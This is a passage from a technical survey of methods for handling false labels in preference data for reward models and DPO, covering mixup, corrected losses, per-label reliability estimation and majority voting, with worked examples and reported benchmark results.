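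Mixing shrinks the signal by the same factor as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio in the labels doesn't change. With the items in random order, correct labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability and have a variance of 0.25. Mixing two of them multiplies this variance by the same factor as the noise variance.

A linear model shows that lower variance alone may not reduce the damage from false labels. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and a developer fits it by least squares, with labels recoded as −½ and ½ and every pair present in both orders. The fit depends only on the average products of features with one another and of features with labels. Mixing randomly drawn examples multiplies both sets of averages by the same factor, which cancels. Mixup therefore produces the same reward model as ordinary training, and each false label does just as much damage. Mixup can help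 only if the model is flexible enough to treat individual pairs as exceptions.

The mixtures are also not independent evidence, because with 500 labelled pairs, each label takes part in 499 of the 124,750 pairings. Apart from the randomness of λ, the average label over all mixtures is the average of the 500 original labels, which has a standard error of 0.018 at ε = 0.2. If the mixtures had independent errors, the standard error would be about 0.0009, roughly a twentieth of that. For the same reason, a developer should set aside validation pairs before mixing. Otherwise one false label can end up in both the training and validation mixtures, and a model that memorised it will look accurate.

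### Memorising false labels

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes memorisation as matching the distribution of noisy labels at each input. If an input has three labels and two of them are 1, a network that has memorised them predicts 1 with probability two thirds. Most preference pairs have only one label, so a network that memorises a false label predicts the wrong choice with near certainty.

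In ordinary training, a large network can memorise a false label by changing its output only near the mislabelled pair. Under mixup, the false label also appears in mixtures with hundreds of other pairs, each time with a different weight, so a local change no longer fits the training data. Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that interpolations between correctly labelled examples would be easier to learn than interpolations involving random labels. They also expected a larger α to make memorisation harder, because it places the mixtures farther from the original examples.

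The CIFAR-10 experiment supports the hypothesis. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels were replaced with random ones, the mixup network's predictions differed from 85 to 86% of the random labels. The predictions of a network unaffected by those labels would differ from about 90% of them, since a random choice among ten classes matches any given prediction a tenth of the time.

The mixup network's error on the remaining correct labels did rise with the noise level, from 2.27% to 5.84% and then to 18.92%. Dropout prevented memorisation about as well as mixup at all three noise levels, but its errors on the correct labels were higher, at 5.26%, 12.71% and 29.84%. In this experiment, mixup therefore prevented memorisation while letting the network learn more from the correct labels than dropout did.

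The protection fades if training continues for too long. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, trained image networks for far longer than usual on the original labels. On CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, the mixup network's test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes through the data and kept falling in runs of up to 1,600 passes. Ordinary training showed no such decline. Smaller training sets made the decline worse, while random cropping and flipping delayed it.

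Since nobody had corrupted these labels, Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to label noise that mixing itself creates. They analyse it in a least-squares regression on fixed features. For a single parameter θ, their solution reads

θ(t) − θ* = (θ(0) − θ*)e^(−kt) + (1 − e^(−kt))n

where θ* is the value that clean labels would give, n is the shift due to noise, and k is the speed of learning. The starting error fades while the noise term grows from zero to n. If θ starts 1 too low and the noise shifts it 0.3 upward, training passes through the correct value at kt ≈ 1.5 and then settles 0.3 too high. Stopping partway gives a better model than finishing. Liu and colleagues chose regression because cross-entropy is hard to analyse directly, so the formula explains their image results by analogy.

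This decline is likely to be most severe when there are few labels, and reward models for robots often have only a few hundred. Training loss gives a rough warning of it. For α = 1 and equally many labels of 0 and 1, a bound by Liu and colleagues implies that the average mixup loss can't fall below 0.25. A network reaches 0.25 only if it reproduces every mixed label, including those made from false labels. If 20% of the labels are uniform flips and the true preferences are clear-cut, a network that predicts the average mixed label has a loss of about 0.57. A loss well below 0.57 therefore suggests that the network has started to memorise errors.

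### Whether false labels spread

Xie and colleagues give no calculation for their objection that false labels spread through the mixtures, but the calculation is short. With independent errors at ε = 0.2, the mixtures divide as follows:

| False labels in the mixture | Share of mixtures | Average weight on false labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0 |
| One | 32% | ½ |
| Two | 4% | 1 |

When 20% of the original pairs have false labels, 36% of mixtures contain at least one false label (32% contain one and 4% contain two). The average weight on false labels is still 0.32 × ½ + 0.04 = 0.20, for any α. Correcting a false label changes the slope of the loss, σ(Δ̃) − ỹ, by that label's weight, so the false labels have the same total weight in training as before, spread over more examples.

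The share of mixtures whose label falls on the wrong side of one half doesn't grow either. A false label with the smaller weight can distort the mixed label but can't move it across one half. That happens only when the example with the larger weight has a false label, which is the case 20% of the time.

Xie and colleagues are therefore right that errors reach more of the training data, but this doesn't necessarily make learning worse. Spreading an error thinly helps a network that would otherwise have memorised it, and makes no difference in the linear least-squares model. As Zhang and colleagues replaced more labels, mixup's advantage over ordinary training, measured by the lowest test error during training, grew from 6.8 percentage points with 20% replaced to 7.5 with 50% and 11.2 with 80%. It should have shrunk if the spread of errors outweighed the benefit.

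Those results come from conditions that favour mixup, with independent errors and a fixed set of 50,000 images. Hosseini and colleagues point out that in interactive robot learning, errors in the reward model also affect the robot's behaviour, which in turn affects the clips that annotators compare next. Averaging labels can't correct a poor choice of clips. The objection is also much stronger when the errors in different pairs are in the same direction.

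### Errors with a pattern

Mixup reduces the effect of label errors that are hard to predict from the pair. It trains the network to vary smoothly between examples, so if one pair is labeled wrongly and similar pairs are labeled correctly, the network's prediction will follow the majority. If similar pairs have similar errors, their labels agree, and smoothing doesn't correct them.

If a quarter of the pairs in a dataset have a misleading feature and a flip rate of 65%, and the rest have a flip rate of 5%, the average is again 20%. But a misleading pair whose correct label is 1 has an expected label of 0.35, and so does a mixture of two such pairs. Mixing the pair equally with an ordinary one, whose expected label is 0.95, gives 0.65. This is on the correct side of 0.5, but it doesn't teach the network to rank the misleading pair correctly, because a network that can detect the feature can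 match all these averages by ranking misleading pairs backwards and ordinary pairs correctly.

Flip rates can easily exceed one half in some regions. In one error model that Li and colleagues propose, a label is flipped with probability min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two clips. A quarter of the labels are false at d² = 4, half at d² = 2, and all at d² ≤ 1. If close pairs are rare, the average flip rate for the whole dataset can still be low.

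In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) link the chance that a label in language data is flipped to the length of the answers, how improbable their wording is under a language model, and the reward margin. They reason that long or convoluted answers are harder to judge. This difficulty may leave every flip rate below one half. In that case, the expected labels keep their direction but shrink more for difficult pairs, so the model will underestimate how strongly people prefer one item in those pairs.

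A bias toward longer answers is more harmful. If annotators choose the longer answer, their labels depend on the difference in length, which can be averaged well. Mixing then reinforces the bias as it would a genuine preference, and may even favour the bias over a subtler standard that doesn't vary linearly. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali et al., 2025) instead treats biases such as length as separate objectives, so that training can isolate them from the preference it is meant to learn.

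When an annotator consistently reverses labels, the effect under mixup depends on how pairs are assigned to annotators. If this annotator alone labels one kind of pair, such as all the clips of a robot opening doors, the flip rate there is 100% and the network learns the opposite preference for doors. Mixup doesn't prevent this, because the reversed labels vary as smoothly as correct ones.

If pairs go to annotators at random, the reversed labels end up among correct labels of similar pairs. One reversed annotator in four then acts like uniform flips at ε = 0.25, so the expected mixed label is 0.25 + 0.5ỹ*, which still favors the same option as the correct mixed label ỹ*. That doesn't guarantee a usable reward model. Hosseini and colleagues found that with one reversed annotator in four, MCP's success rate stayed near zero on one robot task.

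### Averages and the Bradley-Terry model

Even with perfect annotators, mixing relies on a claim about geometry. Suppose the reward is linear in its inputs, which is the most favourable case, since the margin of a mixture is then the average of the two margins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal mixing of pairs with margins of 4 and −1 gives:

| | Margin | Probability that the first item wins |
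|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Pair 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Mixed pair, from its margin | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Average of the two probabilities | | 0.63 |

The reward implies a probability of 0.82 for the mixed pair, but mixup trains the network towards 0.63, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.51. No linear reward can match the Bradley-Terry probabilities of both original pairs and also match their average on the mixed pair. The conflict arises because the logistic function flattens at large margins. Pair 1 is much clearer than pair 2, but its probability can't exceed 1, so averaging the probabilities loses most of that difference.

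With other weights, the two answers can fall on opposite sides of one half. At λ = 0.3 the mixed margin is 0.5, so the first item should win with probability 0.62, but the averaged probability is 0.48. Recorded labels make the problem worse because they give only the direction of a preference. If annotators correctly label these two pairs 1 and 0, the mixed label favours the second item whenever λ is below 0.5, but the mixed margin favours the first item whenever λ is above 0.2. With α = 1, 30% of draws fall between these values, where mixing two correct labels produces a label on the wrong side.

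How often this happens across a dataset depends on how the margins are distributed. It happens in a quarter of mixtures with opposite labels, and so in an eighth of all mixtures, when the reward is linear, α = 1 and the absolute margins follow an exponential distribution. Such errors don't necessarily distort the ranking. In the linear least-squares model, for example, they cancel exactly because mixup and ordinary training give the same fit. But a flexible network can memorise them, and Liu and colleagues' account of over-training is about errors of this kind.

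Liu and colleagues also state a theorem that the probability of mixing creating a noisy label is at least the distance between the true label probabilities at the mixed input and the averaged ones. For two possible labels, this distance is the difference between the probabilities, here 0.82 − 0.63 = 0.19. As printed, the theorem compares the most probable label under each distribution. The example contradicts that version, since both probabilities exceed one half and the most probable label is therefore the same. The bound does hold for labels drawn at random from the two distributions, which is enough to support the broader conclusion that mixing distorts label probabilities unless they are linear in the input.

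The distortion is small when the margins are close together. With margins of 0.4 and −0.1 instead of 4 and −1, both calculations give 0.54. In general, the gap between the two probabilities is at most 0.012 times the squared difference between the margins, so pairs whose margins differ by 1 or less cause almost no conflict. The pattern is similar in Liu and colleagues' regression analysis, where the error from mixing is at least proportional to λ(1 − λ) times the squared distance between the two inputs if the target function curves upward everywhere.

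This suggests mixing examples that resemble each other, and *C-Mixup* (2022) does so for regression by choosing partners with similar labels more often. One of its experiments added random noise to the training labels, with a standard deviation 30% as large as that of the labels themselves:

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Plain mixup | *C-Mixup* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, error (lower is better) | 0.0381 | 0.0375 | 0.0360 |
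| ShapeNet1D, object images, error (lower is better) | 5.553 | 5.329 | 5.185 |
| DTI, drug and protein binding, correlation (higher is better) | 0.334 | 0.307 | 0.356 |

Plain mixup improved results on two tasks and worsened them on the third, though the reported uncertainties overlap for exchange rates and drug binding. Mixing similar examples gave the best average on all three.

The idea doesn't transfer directly to preferences. With labels of 0 and 1, matching by label similarity would mix only examples with the same label, which produces no soft labels. A developer would have to match pairs by their estimated margins instead. Those estimates come from the reward model still in training, so its early mistakes would influence which pairs are mixed later.

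### Mixtures that are not possible behaviours

Real rewards are rarely linear in the inputs, so even the direction of a mixed label can be wrong when both original labels agree. Suppose a robot passes to the left of a post in one clip and to the right in another. An annotator compares each with a clip in which the robot stops short of the post, and prefers the robot that gets past. Both labels are 1 and correct. Averaging the two successful clips at λ = 0.5 gives a clip in which the robot drives straight through the post, and the mixed label of 1 ranks this above stopping.

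Liu and colleagues use the term manifold intrusion for mixtures that fall among real examples of a different class. In image classification, a blend of two classes may resemble a third. Preferences have no third class, so the equivalent is a blend whose correct label is the opposite of the one it gets. Lowering α makes such blends rarer, but more accurate labels don't.

A mixture that no robot could produce has no correct label. Training on it does little harm if the robot never makes a similar movement, but reinforcement learning steers the robot towards movements that score highly. If the average of two good movements is bad and nearly feasible, training on it can raise the score of a similar movement that the robot will later try.

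Averaging the margins of the two pairs avoids invented behaviours but still conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model. For example, margins of 4 and −1 average to 1.5, which the model converts to a probability of about 0.82, while the correct labels of 1 and 0 average to 0.5. A developer who mixes the clips instead can replay a few dozen mixtures in the simulator and check whether a person would agree with the mixed labels.

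## Correcting the training loss with an explicit model of errors

A developer can build an assumption about how labels go wrong into the loss. The simplest assumption is that every label has the same known probability ε, below one half, of being flipped. This assumption appears in the formula as a number that other people can check or change, whereas mixup depends on conditions that can go unstated.

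### The conservative loss

Write L(y) for the cross-entropy loss of a pair whose label is y. Since the recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, an obvious step is to weight the two possible labels by their probabilities:

L_cons = (1 − ε)L(y) + εL(1 − y)

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so this amounts to replacing each 1 with 1 − ε and each 0 with ε. Researchers have long used the same trick in image classification, where it is called label smoothing. In a 2023 note, Mitchell applied it to DPO and called the result conservative DPO, or cDPO.

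For a label of 1, the slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε). At ε = 0.2, it reaches zero where σ(Δ) = 0.8, at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. Above that value, training lowers the margin even when the label is correct.

The conservative loss limits memorisation but doesn't undo the noise. If 20% of the labels on clear pairs are false, the average label is 0.8, and ordinary training already settles at a margin of 1.39. Smoothing those labels lowers their average to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the margin settles at 0.75. If a network fits one false label exactly, the margin stops at −1.39 under the conservative loss, whereas ordinary training would push it down indefinitely.

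### The unbiased loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the plus sign to a minus and rescale:

L_unb = [(1 − ε)L(y) − εL(1 − y)] / (1 − 2ε)

They call DPO with this loss robust DPO, or rDPO. To see what it does on average, let y* again be the correct label. Under uniform flips, the numerator averages to

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(y*) − εL(1 − y*)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(1 − y*) − εL(y*)]

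The two terms in L(1 − y*) cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(y*), which equals (1 − 2ε)L(y*). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(y*), the loss on the clean label.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the first item in a pair is better, with a margin of 2. Then L(1) = 0.127 and L(0) = 2.127. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127)/0.6 = −0.540 for a correct label and 2.794 for a false one. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.127, which is the loss L(1) for the correct label.

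The loss can also be read as ordinary cross-entropy with labels outside the range 0 to 1. It replaces 1 with (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and 0 with −ε/(1 − 2ε), which are 1.33 and −0.33 at ε = 0.2. Flips move the average label towards one half, and the new values move it back by the same factor.

No predicted probability can reach 1.33, so the loss on a single example has no minimum. It falls to −1.66 at a margin of 5 and −3.33 at a margin of 10. Only the average over many similar pairs behaves like the clean loss. A network large enough to fit each pair separately can keep lowering its training loss by increasing the margin of every recorded choice, including the false ones.

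### The likelihood of the recorded label

A developer can also use the same ε in a likelihood loss. Under uniform flips, the recorded label is 1 with probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of whichever label was recorded. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased, because its average value differs from the clean loss. But a model with the true preference probabilities still minimises the average loss, because it also predicts the frequencies of the noisy labels. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this result and build their method on this loss.

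The slopes at a margin of 3, with ε = 0.2, show how differently the losses act. A negative slope raises the margin.

| Loss | Correct label | False label | Average with 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.047 | 0.953 | 0.153 |
| Conservative | 0.153 | 0.753 | 0.273 |
| Unbiased | −0.381 | 1.286 | −0.047 |
| Likelihood | −0.035 | 0.119 | −0.004 |

The unbiased loss matches the clean loss on average by enlarging every gradient, so a false label does more damage on its own pair than in ordinary training. The likelihood loss cuts the false label's gradient to an eighth, and cuts it further when the label contradicts the model more strongly. This helps once the model ranks most pairs correctly but hurts if the model has started out wrong.

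### Variance and a wrong flip rate

As ε approaches one half, the unbiased loss becomes very noisy. Its effective labels are 3 and −2 at ε = 0.4, and 5.5 and −4.5 at ε = 0.45. Their variance due to flips is ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)², which rises from 0.44 at ε = 0.2 to 6 at ε = 0.4 and about 25 at ε = 0.45.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive a matching increase in the data needed for a simplified language model whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. Under their bound, noisy labels require roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. They point out that dropping the denominator from the loss keeps the variance bounded. However, this also shrinks the average slope by the same factor, so it recovers no information.

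The derivation also assumes that the developer knows ε. Suppose the true rate is ε, the developer enters e, and annotators without errors would prefer the first item with probability p. The average effective label is then

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e)

With a true rate of 0.2, entering 0.1 gives an average of 0.875 on clear pairs and a margin of 1.95, which is too small but better than the 1.39 of ordinary training. Entering 0.3 gives an average of 1.25, so the margins on clear pairs grow at a steady rate however much data there is. If 60% of annotators would prefer one response in a pair, the estimate becomes 65%. The ranking stays correct as long as both rates are below one half. Guessing too low is safer than guessing too high, because the worst result is the same as ordinary training.

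In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation. Errors in the held-out labels make this less reliable, just as they do when tuning α for mixup.

### Tests of the conservative and unbiased losses

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, wrote continuations of review openings, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. They trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear difference, after flipping each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with the unbiased loss, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the conservative loss 0.83. The test favoured the unbiased loss, because the labels were flipped exactly as that loss assumes.

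Robust DPO and label smoothing did less well in later reruns. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models on UltraFeedback prompts without adding noise. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. On Mistral-7B, robust DPO scored 28.1%, label smoothing 29.7% and ordinary DPO 28.5%. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 37.3%, 41.3% and 40.8%, in the same order.

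*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared conservative DPO with ordinary DPO, again on the original UltraFeedback labels. Conservative DPO won less than half of the comparisons in 18 of 21 combinations of model and test set. In robotics, Cheng and colleagues added label smoothing to PEBBLE with 30% uniform flips. The success rate rose from 22% to 28% on a button-pressing task but fell from 9% to 4% on a hammering task. However, they only smoothed labels from 1 to 0.95, which corresponds to ε = 0.05, far below the true rate of 30%.

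These results don't contradict the derivation. The noise in UltraFeedback is probably not uniform, and nobody knows its rate.

Some papers print the conservative formula, which has a plus sign, under the name robust DPO, so readers also need to check which loss a paper ran. Xu and colleagues describe robust losses as a technique "also known as label smoothing". Cho and colleagues credit their rDPO baseline to Park and colleagues in their setup, but credit robust DPO to Ray Chowdhury's group in their review of earlier work. The unbiased loss has a minus sign and falls below zero on pairs the model ranks confidently. If a training log for "robust DPO" never shows a negative loss on any pair, the code is probably running the conservative version.

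### Sparse outliers

A developer may suspect that a few labels are badly wrong without knowing any flip rate. R3M, the method in Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives each pair its own correction δ. Let Δ here be the margin in favour of the recorded choice. The probability of that choice becomes σ(Δ + δ), and training minimises

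−log σ(Δ + δ) + c|δ|

where c is a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. A positive δ explains a surprising label as the annotator's mistake, so the reward model doesn't have to. The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the reward model fixed, the best correction has a closed form,

δ = max(log(1/c − 1) − Δ, 0)

and then the reward model takes an ordinary gradient step with δ in place.

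Substituting this δ into the slope shows that the method caps the push of any label at c. With c = 0.3, corrections begin below a margin of 0.85. A false label with a margin of −3 gets δ = 3.85, which reduces its push from 0.953 to 0.3. A correct label with a margin of 3 keeps its push of 0.047, so the false label's push is about six times as large instead of twenty.

The assumption is that the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset, so a constant 10% flip rate violates it. The outliers may be deliberate and may fall on any pairs. The theorem bounds the error of the learned reward when the loss is averaged over n pairs and the penalty is 1/n. At that penalty every correction is zero, because raising one δ lowers the averaged loss at a rate below 1/n. As printed, the theorem therefore covers ordinary training with bounded rewards and doesn't show that the corrections help.

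The evidence for them is experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with ten random seeds each, and reported the return as a share of the return from training on the true reward. Their hardest test used an annotator who reverses preferences on the clearest pairs. With about 25% of pairs reversed, R3M raised the share from 0.09 to 0.21 on HalfCheetah, from 0.21 to 0.26 on Ant and from 0.08 to 0.16 on Hopper, but all three robots still failed. With 6% reversed, the share rose from 0.88 to 0.92 on Ant and fell from 0.94 to 0.90 on HalfCheetah.

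On HH-RLHF with its original labels, a Llama-2 7B model trained with R3M beat its starting model on 64.1% of 800 prompts, compared with 59.9% for DPO. R3M gave positive corrections to only 1.2% of the pairs. That share is far below the roughly 25% that Wang and colleagues found suspect, but it depends on the penalty, so it is not an estimate of how many labels are false. Cao, Xu and Cho and their colleagues all leave R3M out of their comparisons, so their papers don't test its 2024 results.

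### Selecting labels that are probably clean

RIME either keeps, drops or reverses each label. Cheng and colleagues assume that a network fits correct labels before false ones, so they treat a large loss partway through training as a sign that the label is wrong.

They turn this into a threshold. Suppose the loss on correctly labelled pairs is at most ρ. The model then gives the correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ), and a false label on such a pair must have a loss of at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is approximately −log ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1 this is 2.35. Each update then works as follows:

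1. Set ρ to the largest loss among the labels trusted at the last update.
2. Compute the threshold, and add a tolerance proportional to the spread of the losses. The tolerance shrinks over training.
3. Keep the labels below the threshold.
4. Reverse the labels whose loss exceeds 3 log 10, or about 6.9, where the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 0.1%.
5. Ignore the rest until the next update.

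The tolerance is needed because the robot keeps producing new kinds of behaviour, and even a correct label on an unfamiliar clip can have a large loss. The filter also depends on the quality of the reward model. RIME therefore trains this model beforehand to predict an exploration bonus, which rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the reward model doesn't start from random weights.

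Cheng and colleagues ran each method ten times with 30% uniform flips:

| Task | PEBBLE | Dropping a scheduled share of high-loss labels | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press (success) | 22% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammer (success) | 9% | 38% | 59% |

Much of the gain comes from selection in general, since the simpler filter in the middle column nearly matches RIME on two tasks. On Walker, the advance training alone reached a return of 483 and the filter alone 457, so neither helped much without the other. RIME also needs plenty of labels at this error rate. Halving the Walker labels from 1,000 to 500 lowered its return from 741 to 493.

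Five students without robotics training labelled 100 pairs to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert's reward function, but RIME still learned the backflips. It did much worse in later reruns with reversed annotators and feature-dependent errors, as one would expect. If every clip with some feature has a false label, the network learns those labels early and their losses are small.

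### Flip probabilities that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues replace the single ε in the likelihood loss with a separate ε for each pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates each ε by logistic regression on the reward margin and the answers' length and wording. The method assumes that these features are enough to tell where annotators go wrong.

Training starts with a warmup in which the flip model learns from the language model's early predictions, then alternates between batches that train the flip model and batches that train the language model. A pair whose estimated flip probability ε is one half has no effect on the language model. If ε is above one half, the language model learns the opposite of the recorded label. Losses that use a single flip rate below one half for all pairs can't do this.

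The main experiment used Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. Xu and colleagues scored each label with a logistic model and reversed those scoring above 0.8, tuning the scores to reach a chosen overall flip rate. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test pairs. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's chat data with a wider gap between the two answers.

| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | Conservative | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
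|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden, 0% | 98.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| HH_Golden, 20% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| HH_Golden, 40% | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

On HH_Golden, DPO's accuracy is close to the share of labels left intact. This suggests that it learned the correct order on the untouched kinds of pairs and the reverse order on the others. Correcting for a uniform 40% flip rate can't repair that, because the actual rate is close to 0% for some kinds of pairs and close to 100% for others.

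FA-DPO had a large advantage in this test because the flips came from the same family of models that it fits, though Xu and colleagues limited it to the length features. The rows without added flips are a fairer guide to ordinary use, and they show gains over DPO of 4.9 and 0.7 points.

The probability of a recorded label stays the same if the model swaps every preference probability p for 1 − p and every flip probability ε for 1 − ε. A developer therefore can't determine from the labels alone whether annotators prefer short answers and often make errors, or prefer long answers and rarely make errors. FA-DPO relies on the language model's state after warmup to choose between these explanations. With 20% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, accuracy was 97 to 99% with warmup and 77 to 85% without it. The proof that the flip model converges also assumes that the preference probabilities are already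 correct.

### Inferring reliability during training

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is correct. It assumes that η doesn't depend on the pair, and it learns η along with the language model. Each update has three steps:

1. Compute the probability w that each label is correct, given the current margin Δ in favour of the recorded choice and the annotator's current η. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of w are Δ + log(η/(1 − η)).
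2. Train on wL(y) + (1 − w)L(1 − y), which is the conservative loss with a different amount of smoothing for each label.
3. Move each annotator's η towards the average w of their labels in the batch.

With η = 0.9, a label has w = 0.9 when the model's margin Δ in favour of the recorded choice is 0. A margin of 3 raises w to 0.99, and a margin of −3 lowers it to 0.31. In DPO, the push towards the recorded choice is w − σ(Δ), which stays positive whenever η is above one half. At a margin of −3 it is 0.26, compared with 0.95 in standard DPO, so a false label loses most of its force but is never reversed. Cao and colleagues' statement that a w near zero turns the update towards the opposite preference is therefore not quite right for DPO. Each update has the same slope as the likelihood loss with ε = 1 − η, so RE-PO is in effect that loss with an estimated flip rate for each annotator.

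On the UltraFeedback data, which doesn't identify annotators, Cao and colleagues used a single η for the whole dataset. The length-adjusted win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. The Mistral gain depends on the starting value of η, which was 0.9 for the 35.5% result. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

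Cho and colleagues reran RE-PO and found no such advantage. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, RE-PO won an average of 49.2% of comparisons with DPO. They used different base models and a reward model as the judge, so the two papers don't show why the results differ.

Their own method, PLC-DPO, adds the possibility that neither answer is clearly better. It gives each label three weights, one each for being clean, flipped or a tie. To set them, it standardises the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. High values favour the clean weight, low values the flipped weight and values near zero the tie weight. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and applies these corrections after a warmup, most strongly where one of the three weights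 dominates.

The weights depend on how each pair's margin compares with the average. If the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a standardised value of −1.5, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model agrees with the label. The weights are therefore poor estimates of the flip rate. With 5% of labels flipped, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.27, and with 30% it was 0.47. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the data.

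PLC-DPO averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO over the 57 combinations, and the next best method, the ambiguous rDPO baseline, averaged 55.5%. The test with random flips compared Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on corrupted labels with DPO trained on the original labels, using the 80 Vicuna questions. At a flip rate of 30%, the win rate was 61.9% for PLC-DPO, 38.8% for RE-PO and 26.9% for rDPO. With 80 questions, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

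RIME, FA-DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO all use the model being trained to assess its own training labels. If that model already scores the longer answer higher by a margin of 3, RE-PO with η = 0.9 will give a weight of 0.31 to a correct label that prefers the shorter answer and 0.99 to a false label that prefers the longer one. Cho and colleagues tested how well their weights detect random errors. With 20% of labels corrupted, a flipped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than an untouched pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

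## Collecting several labels per pair and taking a majority

Asking several people about the same pair checks the labels without relying on the model in training. The developer keeps the more frequent answer and trains with the ordinary loss. Each vote here is about a single pair, whereas in conservative voting each label is a vote on a candidate reward function.

### The error rate of a majority

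Suppose three annotators label a pair and each errs independently with probability ε. The majority is false if two of them err or all three do:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

If three annotators each err independently with probability ε = 0.2, exactly two err with probability 0.096 and all three err with probability 0.008, so the majority label is wrong 10.4% of the time. For any odd number of annotators m, the majority's error rate is the sum of C(m, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(m−k) over every k above m/2, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators err.

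| Error rate of one label | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

Majority voting helps most when the labels are already good, and it makes them worse when the error rate is above one half. Adding only a second label does not improve accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or creates a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote of two labels is wrong as often as a single label, and a vote of four is wrong as often as a vote of three.

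### Spending a fixed number of labels

With a budget of 3,000 labels, a developer can label 3,000 pairs once each at 20% error, or label 1,000 pairs three times each and take the majority, which lowers the error to 10.4%. Under Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, a label with flip rate ε is worth roughly (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label, so the 3,000 single labels are worth 1,080 clean labels and the 1,000 majority labels are worth 627. Single labels are worth more in total at any flip rate below 50%, because a vote of three multiplies (1 − 2ε)² by at most 2.25 but uses three times as many labels.

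Collecting three votes per pair becomes the better use of a budget when the pairs themselves are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each prompt. At ε = 0.2, this happens once a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much to produce as to label once.

A developer who has three labels per pair can also train on all of them without voting. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares this with majority voting in a theoretical model where every annotator judges by the same weighted sum of features and the probability of an error follows a logistic curve, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The variance of the learned ranking falls in proportion to 1/m when training uses all m labels per pair, but only in proportion to 1/√m when it uses the majority label.

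In this model, 1,000 pairs with three labels each are therefore as good as 3,000 pairs with one, provided that the developer keeps all the labels. Most of the information about the ranking comes from pairs where the vote could go either way, and taking a majority of m labels leaves the outcome uncertain for only about 1/√m of the pairs. The majority loses little information if most pairs are close, but it loses more as close pairs become rarer.

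Keeping every label loses its advantage when the logistic curve is wrong, for example because annotators also make mistakes on clear pairs. The variance of this method then no longer falls as labels per pair increase, though more pairs still reduce it. Majority voting still improves with more labels per pair, but more slowly than keeping every label does when the curve is right. On two real datasets and one semi-synthetic one, Cheng, Asi and Duchi found that training on all labels gave fewer classification errors than training on majority labels.

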